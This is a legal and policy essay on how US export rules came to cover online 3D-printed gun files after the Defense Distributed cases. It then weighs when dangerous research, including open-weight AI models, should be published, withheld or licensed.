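In May 2013 Defense Distributed put files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol, on its website for anyone to download. Within days the State Department wrote to the company. According to Lawfare, the department told it to request official rulings on whether the ITAR covered the files, and to take them down until it had an answer. The company complied. The department eventually decided that the ITAR covered six of the original files.

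By then the files had spread. Press reports in 2013 said they had been downloaded about 100,000 times in two days, and FindLaw wrote three years later that they had been downloaded "countless times". Any count of downloads from the company's own site leaves out the copies that people passed on afterwards.

Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, sued the State Department in 2015, arguing that it was imposing a prior restraint on speech. They asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have let the company post its files while the case went on. The government replied that people could use the files to make guns that metal detectors would miss, and that the users might include terrorists or embargoed countries.

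The trial judge refused the injunction, and the Fifth Circuit (2016), the federal appeals court that covers Texas, upheld the refusal by two votes to one. The majority did not decide whether the company was likely to win on free speech. The company lost on other requirements for an injunction, the balance of harms and the public interest, according to the summary in Justia's *Defense Distributed v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2016).

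The majority's reasoning depended on which mistake a later court could undo. Wrongly refusing the injunction would only delay the company's publication, but if the judges wrongly granted it, whatever the company posted in the meantime "would remain online essentially forever". 600 Camp's *Have gun, will enjoin* (2016) identifies this passage as relevant to lawsuits about online posting generally. The majority's argument is strong for files that nobody has posted yet, but much weaker for the Liberator files, which, as *The Right to Share Arms?* objects, were already online and would stay there.

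The approach also favors the government in almost any case about publication, because a permanent release will always look worse than a temporary silence. In March 2017 the full Fifth Circuit declined to rehear *Defense Distributed v. United States*. A dissent from that decision complained that the panel had skipped the merits and relied on "a mere assertion" of a national security interest. The complaint has force because the company had taken its files down almost four years earlier, and no appeals court had yet ruled on whether the government could make it do so.

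### The 2018 settlement

The government had won at every stage by January 2018, when the Supreme Court declined to take the case. In April the government asked the trial court to dismiss the rest of the suit, arguing that 3D-printed weapons posed "unique threats" to world peace and national security. Later that month it settled. The Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2019) describes the State Department as abandoning its earlier position. The department agreed to propose a rule removing the files from the Munitions List, to let the company distribute them immediately under a temporary change to the list, and to confirm its approval in a letter.

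In May 2018 the State and Commerce Departments proposed to move most non-automatic and semi-automatic guns, and the related technical data, from the ITAR to the EAR. The State Department's proposal did not mention 3D printing. Under the EAR's ordinary publication rule, posting a gun file online would have ended export control over it. The comment period closed on July 9, the day before the settlement became public.

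On July 27 the State Department issued the temporary change and the letter. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued in federal court in Seattle, and a judge there blocked the change within days. In November 2019 the same court held that the department had acted arbitrarily, because it had recently called the worldwide release of such files a threat to national security and had not explained why it no longer thought so. The ruling was about how agencies must justify their decisions and did not address whether Defense Distributed had a right to publish.

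### How Commerce took over the files

The State and Commerce Departments issued their final rules on January 23, 2020. State's rule matched its proposal in every way relevant here, but Commerce's contained a new clause, section 734.7(c). The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020) that it at first thought its existing rules were adequate. Commenters then pointed out that those rules would release any gun file from export control once someone posted it online.

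BIS conceded that 3D-printed guns had no significant military usefulness. It was concerned that unlimited access would help arms traffickers and terrorists, and that governments would be unable to trace the guns.

Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued on the day the rules came out. They called the new clause toothless and wanted the files to stay under the ITAR. On March 6, three days before the rules were due to take effect, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Plaintiff States' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2020) temporarily kept the files there by blocking only the part of the State Department's rule that dealt with them. The judge found that the states would probably succeed in showing that the public had no fair chance to comment on the clause, which seemed to come "out of left field".

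The case then went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State*, Nelson and Whaley (2021) disagreed about whether judges could review the change. Nelson, writing for a majority of two, held that they could not. The Arms Export Control Act bars courts from reviewing the "designation" of items for the Munitions List, and he read that word to include removing them. A separate law shields the Commerce Department's export rules from the usual procedural challenges. Whaley agreed about Commerce but thought Congress had left removals from the Munitions List open to review.

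Whaley also doubted the State Department's candor. The department had never explained why it settled a case it was winning, or why it kept the settlement quiet until the comment period had closed. It received around 3,000 comments before the deadline, few of them about gun files. After the settlement became public, more than 106,000 people emailed the government about the files.

The court ruled on April 27, 2021, but the injunction stayed in force until the court's formal order, or mandate, on May 26. That day, according to the Federal Register's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021), the files covered by section 734.7(c) left the ITAR and became subject to the EAR.

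The states lost, and the clause they had called toothless replaced the control they preferred. The decision also makes it hard for outsiders to challenge a future carve-out, such as one for AI model weights, by arguing that BIS consulted badly or gave poor reasons. It did not address free speech, because the states were asking for more control and the majority decided only whether courts could review the change.

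### The wording of section 734.7(c)

The clause keeps a file subject to the EAR only if the file meets every part of a fairly narrow description.

The file must be software or technology "for the production of a firearm, or firearm frame or receiver". The frame or receiver houses the firing mechanism, and American law treats it as a gun by itself. BIS took this idea from the Gun Control Act, the main federal law on gun sales. The clause doesn't cover a file for a magazine or a barrel, so posting one online ends EAR control, as publication normally does.

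The gun must also fall under entry 0A501, 0A506, 0A507 or 0A509 on the Commerce Control List. The original clause listed only 0A501. BIS added the others on April 30, 2024, when it created separate entries for semi-automatic rifles, semi-automatic pistols and some related parts. The amendment therefore kept those items under the clause and did not really extend it. The eCFR text of August 2026 still lists all four entries.

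Most shotguns have a different number, 0A502, which the clause does not mention. Read literally, the clause lets a machine-ready shotgun file leave control once someone posts it, which is odd given BIS's worry about untraceable weapons. The clause also omits fully automatic guns, but that makes more sense because they remain on the Munitions List, where the stricter ITAR rules apply.

The next requirement is that someone makes the file available "by posting on the internet". BIS chose this limit because it thought the danger came from easy and untraceable distribution online. The clause does not cover books or magazines, and BIS says that people inside the United States may pass even machine-ready files to each other by hand or by post, as long as no foreign person receives them. Email falls under the ordinary export rules, which treat sending a controlled gun file to a foreign national as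 an export that generally needs a licence, with an exception for Canadians in the United States or Canada.

The file must be in an electronic format "such as AMF or G-code", two formats that manufacturing machines read. Because "such as" makes these formats examples, a person cannot avoid the clause by inventing a new file type.

Finally, the file must be "ready for insertion" into a computer-controlled machine tool, a 3D printer or any other equipment that uses it to produce the gun. Including other equipment lets the rule cover machines that nobody has built yet. Most of the argument about the clause is over the word "ready".

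### Four releases tested against the clause

Anyone who wants to post a file on an open website needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) if a 3D printer can use the file as it stands to make a complete pistol of a listed type. According to its *FAQs for the Commerce Categories I-III (final rule)* (2021), BIS allows no licence exceptions and reviews applications under a "policy of denial", its strictest. It treats an open posting as an export to every country, including embargoed ones. In practice, the licence requirement is a ban. A person who posts without a licence risks up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation.

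BIS says that the EAR continue to apply to a gun file that is already online, regardless of when someone first posted it or how often people have downloaded it. Even if the agency licensed one person to post the file, everyone else would still need their own licence to repost it. By contrast, once someone lawfully publishes ordinary technology, the EAR stop applying to it for everyone.

BIS also refuses to honor any earlier permission, and says the State Department never authorized the posting of any file covered by the clause. That is hard to reconcile with the department's July 2018 letter, which approved the company's files for unlimited release, unless BIS means that the letter no longer had effect after the Seattle court ruled against it.

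A technical drawing of the same pistol in a printed book is free of EAR control. BIS says it does not want to restrict publications of the kind found in a public library. A scan of the page on an open website should also be uncontrolled, since someone would have to turn the drawing into a digital model before a machine could use it. This is an inference from the word "ready" in the rule, and it holds only while the conversion takes real work.

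Designers usually work in computer-aided design (CAD) files, which describe an object's shape. A printer can't read these until software converts them into computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) files, which tell a machine what to do. BIS says the clause covers a CAD file if software can convert it "with no or minimal additional information or manipulation" by the user and the result can run a machine to make a gun, frame or receiver. Anyone unsure whether a file is covered can ask BIS for an official classification.

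This answer appears to go further than the regulation. When BIS issued the rule in 2020, it said that the files people had been calling CAD files were "more accurately described" as CAM files, and that the control affected only files ready for "direct insertion" into a machine. A file that still needs converting is not obviously ready for direct insertion. BIS repeated its broader reading in the Federal Register, so publishers have had warning, but it also says in its guidance that the answers do not replace the rule. A defendant in a criminal case would have a respectable argument that the clause should be read literally.

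A website that serves only verified Americans is the most complicated case. BIS presumes that any online posting is a worldwide release. To rebut this, the publisher must actually know that everyone downloading the file is in the United States or Canada, is not a national of any other country and is not on a government list of prohibited parties. Asking visitors to tick a box is not enough. (In a separate answer BIS also accepts US permanent residents and certain protected immigrants.)

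If the publisher does all this, the ban on posting does not apply to those users. But the file is still subject to the EAR, because a publisher who screens users has not made it available to the public without restriction. The publisher can give the file to Americans without a licence, but anyone who sends it abroad is making an ordinary export. Defense Distributed runs a site of roughly this kind. *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026) reports that since 2020 the organization has published its files through encrypted transfers and screened out people outside the United States. Screening by location alone would not satisfy BIS, since a foreign student in Ohio is also a foreign person.

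### Whether small changes defeat the rule

Critics have said from the start that people could get around the clause by changing a file slightly. The states told the Ninth Circuit that moving control of the files to the Commerce Department "would effectively deregulate" them. *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key to Preventing the Proliferation*, by the gun-control group Everytown, quotes this argument with approval. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington also thought the clause looked narrower than the ITAR controls it replaced. The judge cited the states' evidence that printing a gun takes "virtually no expertise" even when the printer can't initially read the file's format.

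BIS's broad reading of "ready" handles simple conversions well, since it covers exactly the file that the states' witness described. A person who posts most of a file now and supplies the rest later may be evading the EAR, which is an offence, as is helping somebody else violate them. But these provisions depend on proof of intent or involvement, so they would not obviously catch two strangers who each post half of a design for their own reasons.

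Under the broad reading, a publisher cannot tell from the file alone whether it is controlled, because that depends on what conversion software can do. As software improves, a design that took a skilled person a day to prepare for a machine in 2020 may take one click a few years later, and it would then come under the clause without anyone having changed it. BIS offers classification requests as a remedy, but they help a company with a lawyer more than a hobbyist, who has to ask the government about a file before feeling safe posting it.

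BIS deliberately left gaps in the rule that remain however "ready" is interpreted. Under the EAR, it is lawful to post files online for parts other than the frame or receiver, and to mail a USB drive of gun files to an American customer. Defense Distributed sold its files on drives by mail from August to November 2018, after it had taken them off its website. The states argued that a publisher could also use some offline route to make a file "published" under the general rule, after which anyone could export it. The wording leaves room for that, because the clause applies only to files that someone posts online.

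### The book and the disk in *Karn*

The American government had already argued in the 1990s that the same information could be free on paper and controlled in electronic form. In 1994 an engineer named Philip Karn asked the State Department about Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which prints the source code of several encryption programs. The department replied that the book was in the public domain. Karn then asked about a disk containing the same code, and the department ruled that the disk was on the Munitions List. It reasoned that the disk put each program in a separate file, which a user could easily turn into working software.

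Karn sued, and in 1996 a federal trial judge in Washington dismissed *Karn v. Department of State*. The judge held that courts could not review the department's decision to list the disk, relying on the same provision that Nelson applied to gun files 25 years later. He assumed that source code was speech but upheld the control under a fairly lenient test, because the control was aimed at what the disk could do and not at the ideas in it. Responsibility for most encryption then passed to the Commerce Department. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 because of that change and never ruled on the difference between the book and the disk.

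The difference was a thin one even then, since anybody willing to type could turn the book into the disk. But the department had identified something real, which is that a control can depend on how much work a recipient still has to do. BIS's test of "minimal" manipulation rests on the same idea and applies it more sensibly. Under section 734.7(c) a file does not become controlled merely by being electronic, so a PDF of a gunsmithing manual can stay online. (The encryption carve-out in section 734.7(b) still follows the older distinction.)

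### What the New Jersey case decided about speech

BIS claimed in 2020 that its clause did not violate the First Amendment, because the files are "functional" and can cause a machine to make a gun. No appeals court has ruled on that claim as it applies to section 734.7(c). The closest decision concerned a state law.

In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed if it did not stop publishing gun files for the state's residents. That November the state made it a crime to distribute such files, by any means, to anyone in New Jersey who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The law covers magazines and other components as well as whole guns, and it applies to transfers between Americans, which BIS has no power to regulate. The company challenged both the threat and the law, and the parties spent years arguing over whether a court in Texas or New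 Jersey should hear the case.

In February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, ruled for the state. Judge Krause, writing for the court, held that the First Amendment can cover computer code but does not cover "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose or use. She compared writing such code to building a car engine. To decide whether particular code is covered, a court must consider facts such as the kind of code, who is communicating with whom, and the code's purpose. The company had relied on earlier encryption decisions. Krause read *Bernstein* as resting on how cryptographers use source code, and she disagreed with *Junger*, which had treated all source code as protected.

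Defense Distributed lost because its complaint listed many file types without explaining what each one did or what ideas it conveyed. Some of the files, such as text notes about federal gun laws, did not seem to fall under the New Jersey law at all. The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add detail, but it declined. Krause therefore did not decide whether the First Amendment covers CAD or CAM files.

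The ruling helps BIS, since a file that only runs a printer looks like the judge's example of purely functional code. It helps less with the design files that BIS also claims to control, because engineers study and discuss those. New Jersey punishes people after they distribute a file, whereas BIS requires permission beforehand and plans to refuse it. If the First Amendment covers any of the files, BIS would have to defend a prior restraint.

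Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more", or only code with additional signs of expression. New Jersey at first chose not to respond. According to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), the Court asked for a response on September 24, and the state filed its opposition on November 25. By the start of December, the Court had not said whether it would hear the case.

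### Whether the files became harder to find

There is little evidence that section 734.7(c) has made gun files scarce. The Liberator files were still freely available years after the State Department had them taken down, and nothing in the clause would remove them from a foreign server. BIS holds that the EAR apply to an American file wherever it goes, but the agency cannot easily enforce that against an anonymous person abroad. A file that a foreign designer creates and posts outside the United States is usually not subject to the EAR.

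The clearest apparent effect of the clause is that Defense Distributed now turns away visitors from other countries, but this is weak evidence that the clause works. The company began screening in 2020, when the injunction still kept the files under the ITAR, so the screening shows at most that export controls of some kind influence an easily located American company with a history of lawsuits.

Enforcement also provides little evidence. BIS's answers on 3D printing describe the penalties at length and praise its investigators, but give no example of anyone punished for posting a gun file. A lack of public cases could mean that the threat of punishment deters people, or equally that those who repost files use false names and BIS doesn't pursue them.

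The clause also does not address much of the harm that worried the states. They feared guns without serial numbers in the hands of their own residents, and plastic guns that courthouse metal detectors would miss. BIS regulates exports and says that other laws govern making or owning a printed gun inside the United States. A resident of Seattle can receive a file from a properly screened American website without anyone breaking the EAR.

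The clause gives BIS power over the next person who wants to post a file that the public already has, and over large American websites that would rather delete a file than risk a penalty. This power is most useful for a new design that its author has not yet shared, and least useful for the Liberator, which people had been copying for almost seven years before BIS wrote the clause.

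## Judging whether a decision to publish needs control

A government that wants to act before copies spread has to judge the work before publication, when nobody can be sure what harm it would do. That judgment depends on how bad the misuse could be, how much the release would add to what people can already get, whether someone else is about to publish the same thing, whether defenders would gain as much as attackers, and what would be lost by delaying it.

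### How severe the misuse could be

Severe potential harm doesn't by itself make publishing a mistake. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that greater potential harm magnifies the security effect of disclosure, whether that effect is good or bad. A flaw in Facebook's software is more dangerous to reveal than one in a small website, but also more valuable to fix.

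Some writers think that if the potential harm is severe enough, that alone should rule out publication. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that releasing the weights of any AI model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction would be irresponsible, partly because users can remove the safeguards. Its example is a model with expert-level knowledge of virology, which might let amateurs engineer a catastrophic weapon. That seems right if the model would give people an ability they otherwise lack. It is less clear what the rule requires when an equally capable model is already free to download.

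### What the release adds

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond the risk from existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating the marginal risk of openly releasing an AI model. The analyst first names the threat and the likely attackers, describes how much of that harm already happens, and lists the existing defences. She then looks for evidence that the release adds risk, assesses how easy it would be to develop new defences, and states her assumptions and uncertainties.

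Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on two kinds of misuse. They judged that the open models of early 2024 added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use them too. They judged the added risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, since anyone could tune an open image model to depict a particular person. But because some of these models run on a phone, they thought it generally infeasible to stop the models from spreading, and favoured a crackdown on the specially tuned versions and the images. So a high marginal risk does not always justify controlling publication.

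OpenAI made a comparison of this kind before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to imitate what a malicious user might do. Even then, it did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and improved at most slightly on existing open models in biology. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

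Results from the same family of tests look more worrying in absolute terms, since a small gap between two models doesn't show that either is safe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on practical know-how relevant to biological weapons, and that the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

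Small increases in risk can also add up. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 10% over the one before, the total ends at about 2.6 times its starting level, though no single step looked alarming. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. It proposes setting a tolerable level of risk first and comparing each addition with that level.

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek adopted a mix of relative and absolute tests in December 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company compares each model with existing ones separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of control. It can release a model weaker than the best open-weight model in an area, but a model that matches or beats that one needs further analysis and approval. If a model reaches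 the global frontier, DeepSeek will publish the weights only with documented evidence of a safety margin below its red lines. The frog problem remains for models at the bottom of this scale, because every strong open release, from any developer, raises the level that the next model can reach without extra scrutiny.

### The value of waiting

An author can reverse a decision to wait but not a decision to publish, so waiting has a value of its own if she can learn something in the meantime. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of information gained by delaying a commitment to an irreversible action.

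Suppose, for illustration, that publishing some work is worth 100 and that a year's delay loses 10. The work has probability *q* of being dangerous, in which case publishing it does 1,000 of harm. A year of study will show for certain whether it is dangerous.

An author who publishes now gets the benefit in every case and causes the harm with probability *q*:

Value of publishing now = 100 − 1,000*q*

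If she waits, she publishes safe work a year late, which is worth 90, and never publishes dangerous work, which is worth 0:

Value of waiting = 90(1 − *q*)

Waiting is better when 90 − 90*q* > 100 − 1,000*q*, which simplifies to 910*q* > 10, or *q* above about 1.1%.

This threshold is well below 10%, the value of *q* at which publishing now stops doing more good than harm on average. An author who checks only whether the average is positive will therefore publish in many cases where she should wait. At *q* = 5%, for example, publishing now is worth 50 and waiting is worth 85.5.

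The model overstates the value of waiting because it assumes that the study never fails. If the study catches only half of the dangerous work, and the author publishes the rest a year late, the threshold doubles to about 2.2%. Another assumption is that the information arrives whether or not anyone acts. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that the economists Arrow and Fisher assumed this when they introduced the idea. But sometimes publication is the only way to learn, because outsiders find what the authors missed, and in those cases the authors learn very little by waiting a year.

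The model also leaves out partial release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the better question is often which release channel to use. They cite the AI model GLM-5.3, whose developer first let vetted security partners test it, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Staged release gives users part of the benefit during the wait. If that cuts the cost of delay from 10 to 5, the threshold for waiting falls to about 0.6%.

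### Whether someone else will publish

So far the model assumes that the work stays secret if its author keeps it secret. Suppose instead that, if the work is dangerous, someone else will publish it during the year with probability 0.9. The world then gets both the benefit of 100 and the harm of 1,000, a net loss of 900, even though the author waited:

Value of waiting = 90(1 − *q*) − 0.9 × 900*q* = 90 − 900*q*

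This exceeds 100 − 1,000*q* when 100*q* > 10, so the threshold rises to 10%. If a rival is certain to publish, waiting is never better. But a rival changes the answer much only when it is very likely to publish, and at a probability of 0.5 the threshold is only about 2.2%.

Authors can misjudge this probability in either direction. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full weights of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version, partly to show that withholding it was futile. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes an example of the opposite mistake. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. When war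 broke out he told colleagues, because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, which started the British bomb project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat.

Shevlane and Dafoe would leave rival publication out of the calculation altogether. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make, since a field in which everyone publishes because someone else will is a field in which everyone publishes. This is persuasive for laboratories that could hold back together, but less so for rivals whom no agreement or law would reach. An American agency considering a licence requirement should therefore ignore the American laboratories that the rule would bind, and count the foreign ones that it wouldn't. (For AI, much depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.)

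### The unilateralist's curse

A dangerous result can be published even if everyone who has it means well. Suppose that ten laboratories have the same dangerous result and that each has an independent 5% chance of misjudging it and publishing. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 40%.

Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. If *N* holders each err independently with probability *p*, the chance of publication is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The most optimistic holder in effect decides for everyone, and a larger group is likely to contain a more extreme optimist. If all ten laboratories instead rely on the same adviser, they will err together and the chance stays at 5%.

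A holder who knows about the curse can correct for it by demanding more evidence before publishing. In one of the paper's examples, estimates of the work's value have a typical error of 1. A lone holder should publish on any estimate above zero, but each of two holders should require at least 0.54, and each of four should require at least 1. Holders could also pool what they know or vote, but that is harder when they don't know who the others are or when discussing the result would reveal it.

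Vetoes produce the same error in reverse. If any one of ten officials can block a paper, and each independently objects to 5% of harmless papers, about 40% of harmless papers will be blocked. A licensing system that needs several agencies to agree could easily have this fault.

Critics reply that lone dissenters have done a great deal of good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, cites Harriet Tubman and the medical reformer Ignaz Semmelweis, and argues that social pressure already suppresses too much independent action. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their advice might not have improved history overall. They also accept that, under their advice, Daniel Ellsberg should apparently not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War. These examples are strong evidence against a general habit of deferring to the group, but weaker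 evidence against caution over a narrow class of technical methods, because none of them involves publishing a weapon design.

### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

An attacker benefits from a publication only if he couldn't have found the information himself and has the skill to use it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe such people as being in the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls into it depends on what the author releases. A new scientific insight mostly helps skilled teams that had not quite reached it, whereas working code helps people who couldn't have written it, and model weights help those who can't afford to train a model.

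Defenders benefit from a publication if it tells them something new, if a defence exists, and if they can distribute that defence at a reasonable cost. Software flaws usually meet these conditions, because a company can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Flaws in locks do not, because the hardware has to be replaced by hand. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole master-key system. Publishing a centrifuge blueprint for uranium enrichment helps defenders even less, because it helps a country build a bomb but does not help anyone protect against one.

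For AI research, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Much AI misuse exploits ordinary social habits, which a software patch can't fix. They give the example of criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. Their conclusion doesn't account for the economic and scientific benefits of openness, so it can't justify withholding research by itself.

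Tse and colleagues are more hopeful about open weights, because defenders can adapt a model and run it on their own systems. They accept that total risk falls only if those defences improve faster than the models and the attackers' access to them. Their argument is probably weakest in biology. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that the balance there may not favour openness, and Shevlane and Dafoe note that some viruses still have no vaccine despite attempts to develop one.

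Authors can sometimes publish evidence of a risk without instructions for causing harm. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models can bring people with little biology training up to expert level on some tasks, but it gives only aggregate results and no instructions. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) measures how easily people can manipulate the sources that AI search tools cite. Its team published the measurements because firms already sell such manipulation, but withheld the templates that would make it easier. Both teams were judging their own work, and few authors conclude that their own paper should not be published.

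### Objections to holding work back

Secrecy can slow down defenders. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) examined a sample of peer-reviewed papers on attacks against language software and found that 36% had no usable public code. Without the code, defenders have to rebuild the attack before they can test their systems against it, and a capable criminal may rebuild it first. This is a good argument for giving defenders the code early, but it supports giving everyone the code only when there are too many defenders to contact or nobody knows who they are.

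A more basic difficulty is that people are guessing at the harms. Kapoor and colleagues found that six of the seven misuse studies they examined were incomplete as analyses of marginal risk, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the added risk of open-weight models as unclear. The waiting model is very sensitive to these guesses. Raising the possible harm from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers the threshold for waiting from 1.1% to 0.1%, while reducing the harm to 200 raises the threshold to about 9%. Nobody can estimate the harm from an unpublished pathogen study to within a factor of ten, so the model is better for identifying which assumption drives a disagreement than for settling it.

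Reviewers also have an incentive to be too cautious. An official who clears a paper that a terrorist then uses will be blamed, but probably nobody will find out if she holds up a paper that would have led to a vaccine. If she feels only a tenth of the harm from delay, she will hold back work once the chance of danger passes about 0.1%, whereas the right threshold in the original model is 1.1%. Authors have the opposite bias, because they get the credit for publishing and seldom suffer the consequences of misuse.

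Written reasons and deadlines would help with both biases. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that anyone restricting AI safety research should record who might misuse it, how much harm is plausible, whether redaction or controlled access would help, how much they are disclosing, and when they will reconsider. The reconsideration date is the most useful item because it stops a temporary delay from becoming permanent through neglect. But the proposed record doesn't include an estimate of what is lost by delaying publication, which makes that loss easy for reviewers to ignore.

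### Which policy the findings favour

Licensing is justified only if the findings on nearly every row of the table below favour it. A single unfavourable finding, such as that a foreign laboratory is about to publish the same method, can remove almost all the benefit of a licence requirement without reducing its burden.

| | Licence before publication | Voluntary review | Leaving publication free |
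|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | One misuse could kill very many people | Serious harm is plausible but hard to estimate | Harm is limited or repairable |
| What the release adds | A missing step that nobody can get elsewhere | Unclear until specialists compare it with existing work | Little beyond what is already public |
| Other holders | Few, and nearly all within the law's reach | Few, and willing to cooperate | Many, including some abroad who will publish soon |
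| Attackers and defenders | Attackers gain and no practical defence exists | Defenders need a head start or a version without the recipe | A defence exists and spreads quickly |
| Delay | Cheap, and study is likely to reveal the danger | Cheap for weeks but not for years | Expensive, or only publication will reveal the flaws |

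## Requiring a licence before publication

The United States has used versions of prepublication licensing for military data, nuclear weapons and patent applications, and Australia has one in force for military technology. American courts have been hostile to such rules, for reasons that are also relevant to how well the rules work.

### How a licensing regime works

A licensing law has to define when authors must apply. It can list technologies, as the Commerce Control List does, or describe a harm, such as helping someone make a pandemic virus. Authors can check a list themselves, but it goes out of date. A description of harm stays current for longer, but authors have to guess how an official would apply it to their work.

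If the trigger covers the method, the biotechnology company with a better way to make a toxin must send its manuscript to a licensing office before submitting it to a journal. The office asks specialists to compare the method with published work and must answer by a deadline. It can approve the paper, ask for cuts, or refuse on grounds set out in the law. The company can appeal against a refusal, ideally to a court. If it publishes without a licence, it risks a fine and its managers risk prison.

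The default outcome when the office misses its deadline matters more than the length of the deadline. If papers are approved automatically, an overworked office will let some dangerous ones through. Automatic refusal means an official can block a paper indefinitely without giving a reason.

The closest large-scale working example is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1952, which lets the American government withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1981), a record of hearings held in 1980, gives figures for fiscal year 1979. The Patent and Trademark Office received 107,409 applications and screened them all against lists of sensitive technologies supplied by the defence agencies. It showed 4,829 to those agencies, which asked for 243 secrecy orders. But 200 of these were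 for applications that already carried classification markings, so the government imposed new secrecy on only about one application in 2,500.

An inventor could petition the Patent Office to lift an order and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Breaking an order could bring two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Agencies normally had to renew an order every year, but they could keep renewing it for a long time. Otto Halpern's patent application on radar stayed secret from 1945 to 1959, and the government paid him $305,000 to settle his claim.

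Licensing research papers would be harder than this, because most scientists with a finished paper want no involvement from the government, whereas an inventor who applies for a patent wants something from it. It is also unclear how much good the secrecy orders did. When the subcommittee's chairman asked how well they had kept technology from America's enemies, the patent official replied that the defence agencies were better placed to answer.

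### The approval rule the ITAR used to contain

Until 1984, a footnote in the ITAR made anyone who wanted to publish technical data responsible for obtaining government approval, even if the data had been developed without government money. The footnote's legal effect was uncertain because the same regulations exempted published data from licensing, and in 1980 the State Department said in a newsletter that the footnote did not require anyone to submit work for review.

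The leading court decision from this period, *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), concerned a sale rather than a publication. Edler, an American aerospace firm, had agreed to give a French company technical help with a tape-wrapping process. The State Department refused the export licences, but Edler sent the information anyway. According to Judge Ely, the trial court fined the company $25,000 and gave Vernon Edler a suspended two-year sentence, on condition that he spend ten weekends in a jail-type institution.

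The Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial because the trial judge had read the rules too broadly. The appeals court limited the licence requirement to data significantly and directly related to specific items on the Munitions List. If the data also had peaceful uses, the requirement applied only if the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient intended the prohibited use. The court said that, read this way, the rules controlled the conduct of helping a foreign company to obtain arms and did not interfere with protected speech.

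*Edler* is therefore much stronger support for licensing a consultant than for licensing an author. A consultant has agreed to help a particular client, while an author has no agreement with her readers and usually doesn't know who they are.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the government on the law, took much the same view in four opinions between 1978 and 1984. The first, sent to President Carter's science adviser, concluded that the ITAR imposed a prior restraint on cryptographic ideas "without meaningful safeguards", in the words of a summary by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The office thought the government might fix this by setting more precise standards for granting and refusing licences, and by taking on the burden of getting a prompt court ruling whenever it blocked a communication.

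The State Department then drafted a revision that narrowed the rules without providing for court review. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981) accepted a licence requirement for firms that help foreign companies under contract, and probably for sales material containing technical data. It considered the requirement presumptively unconstitutional for people with no foreign connection who merely have reason to believe that somebody might take their information abroad and use it to make arms. Its examples were a university lecturer and an engineer who talks about theory with foreign friends at home. It allowed an exception for a grave and immediate threat to national security.

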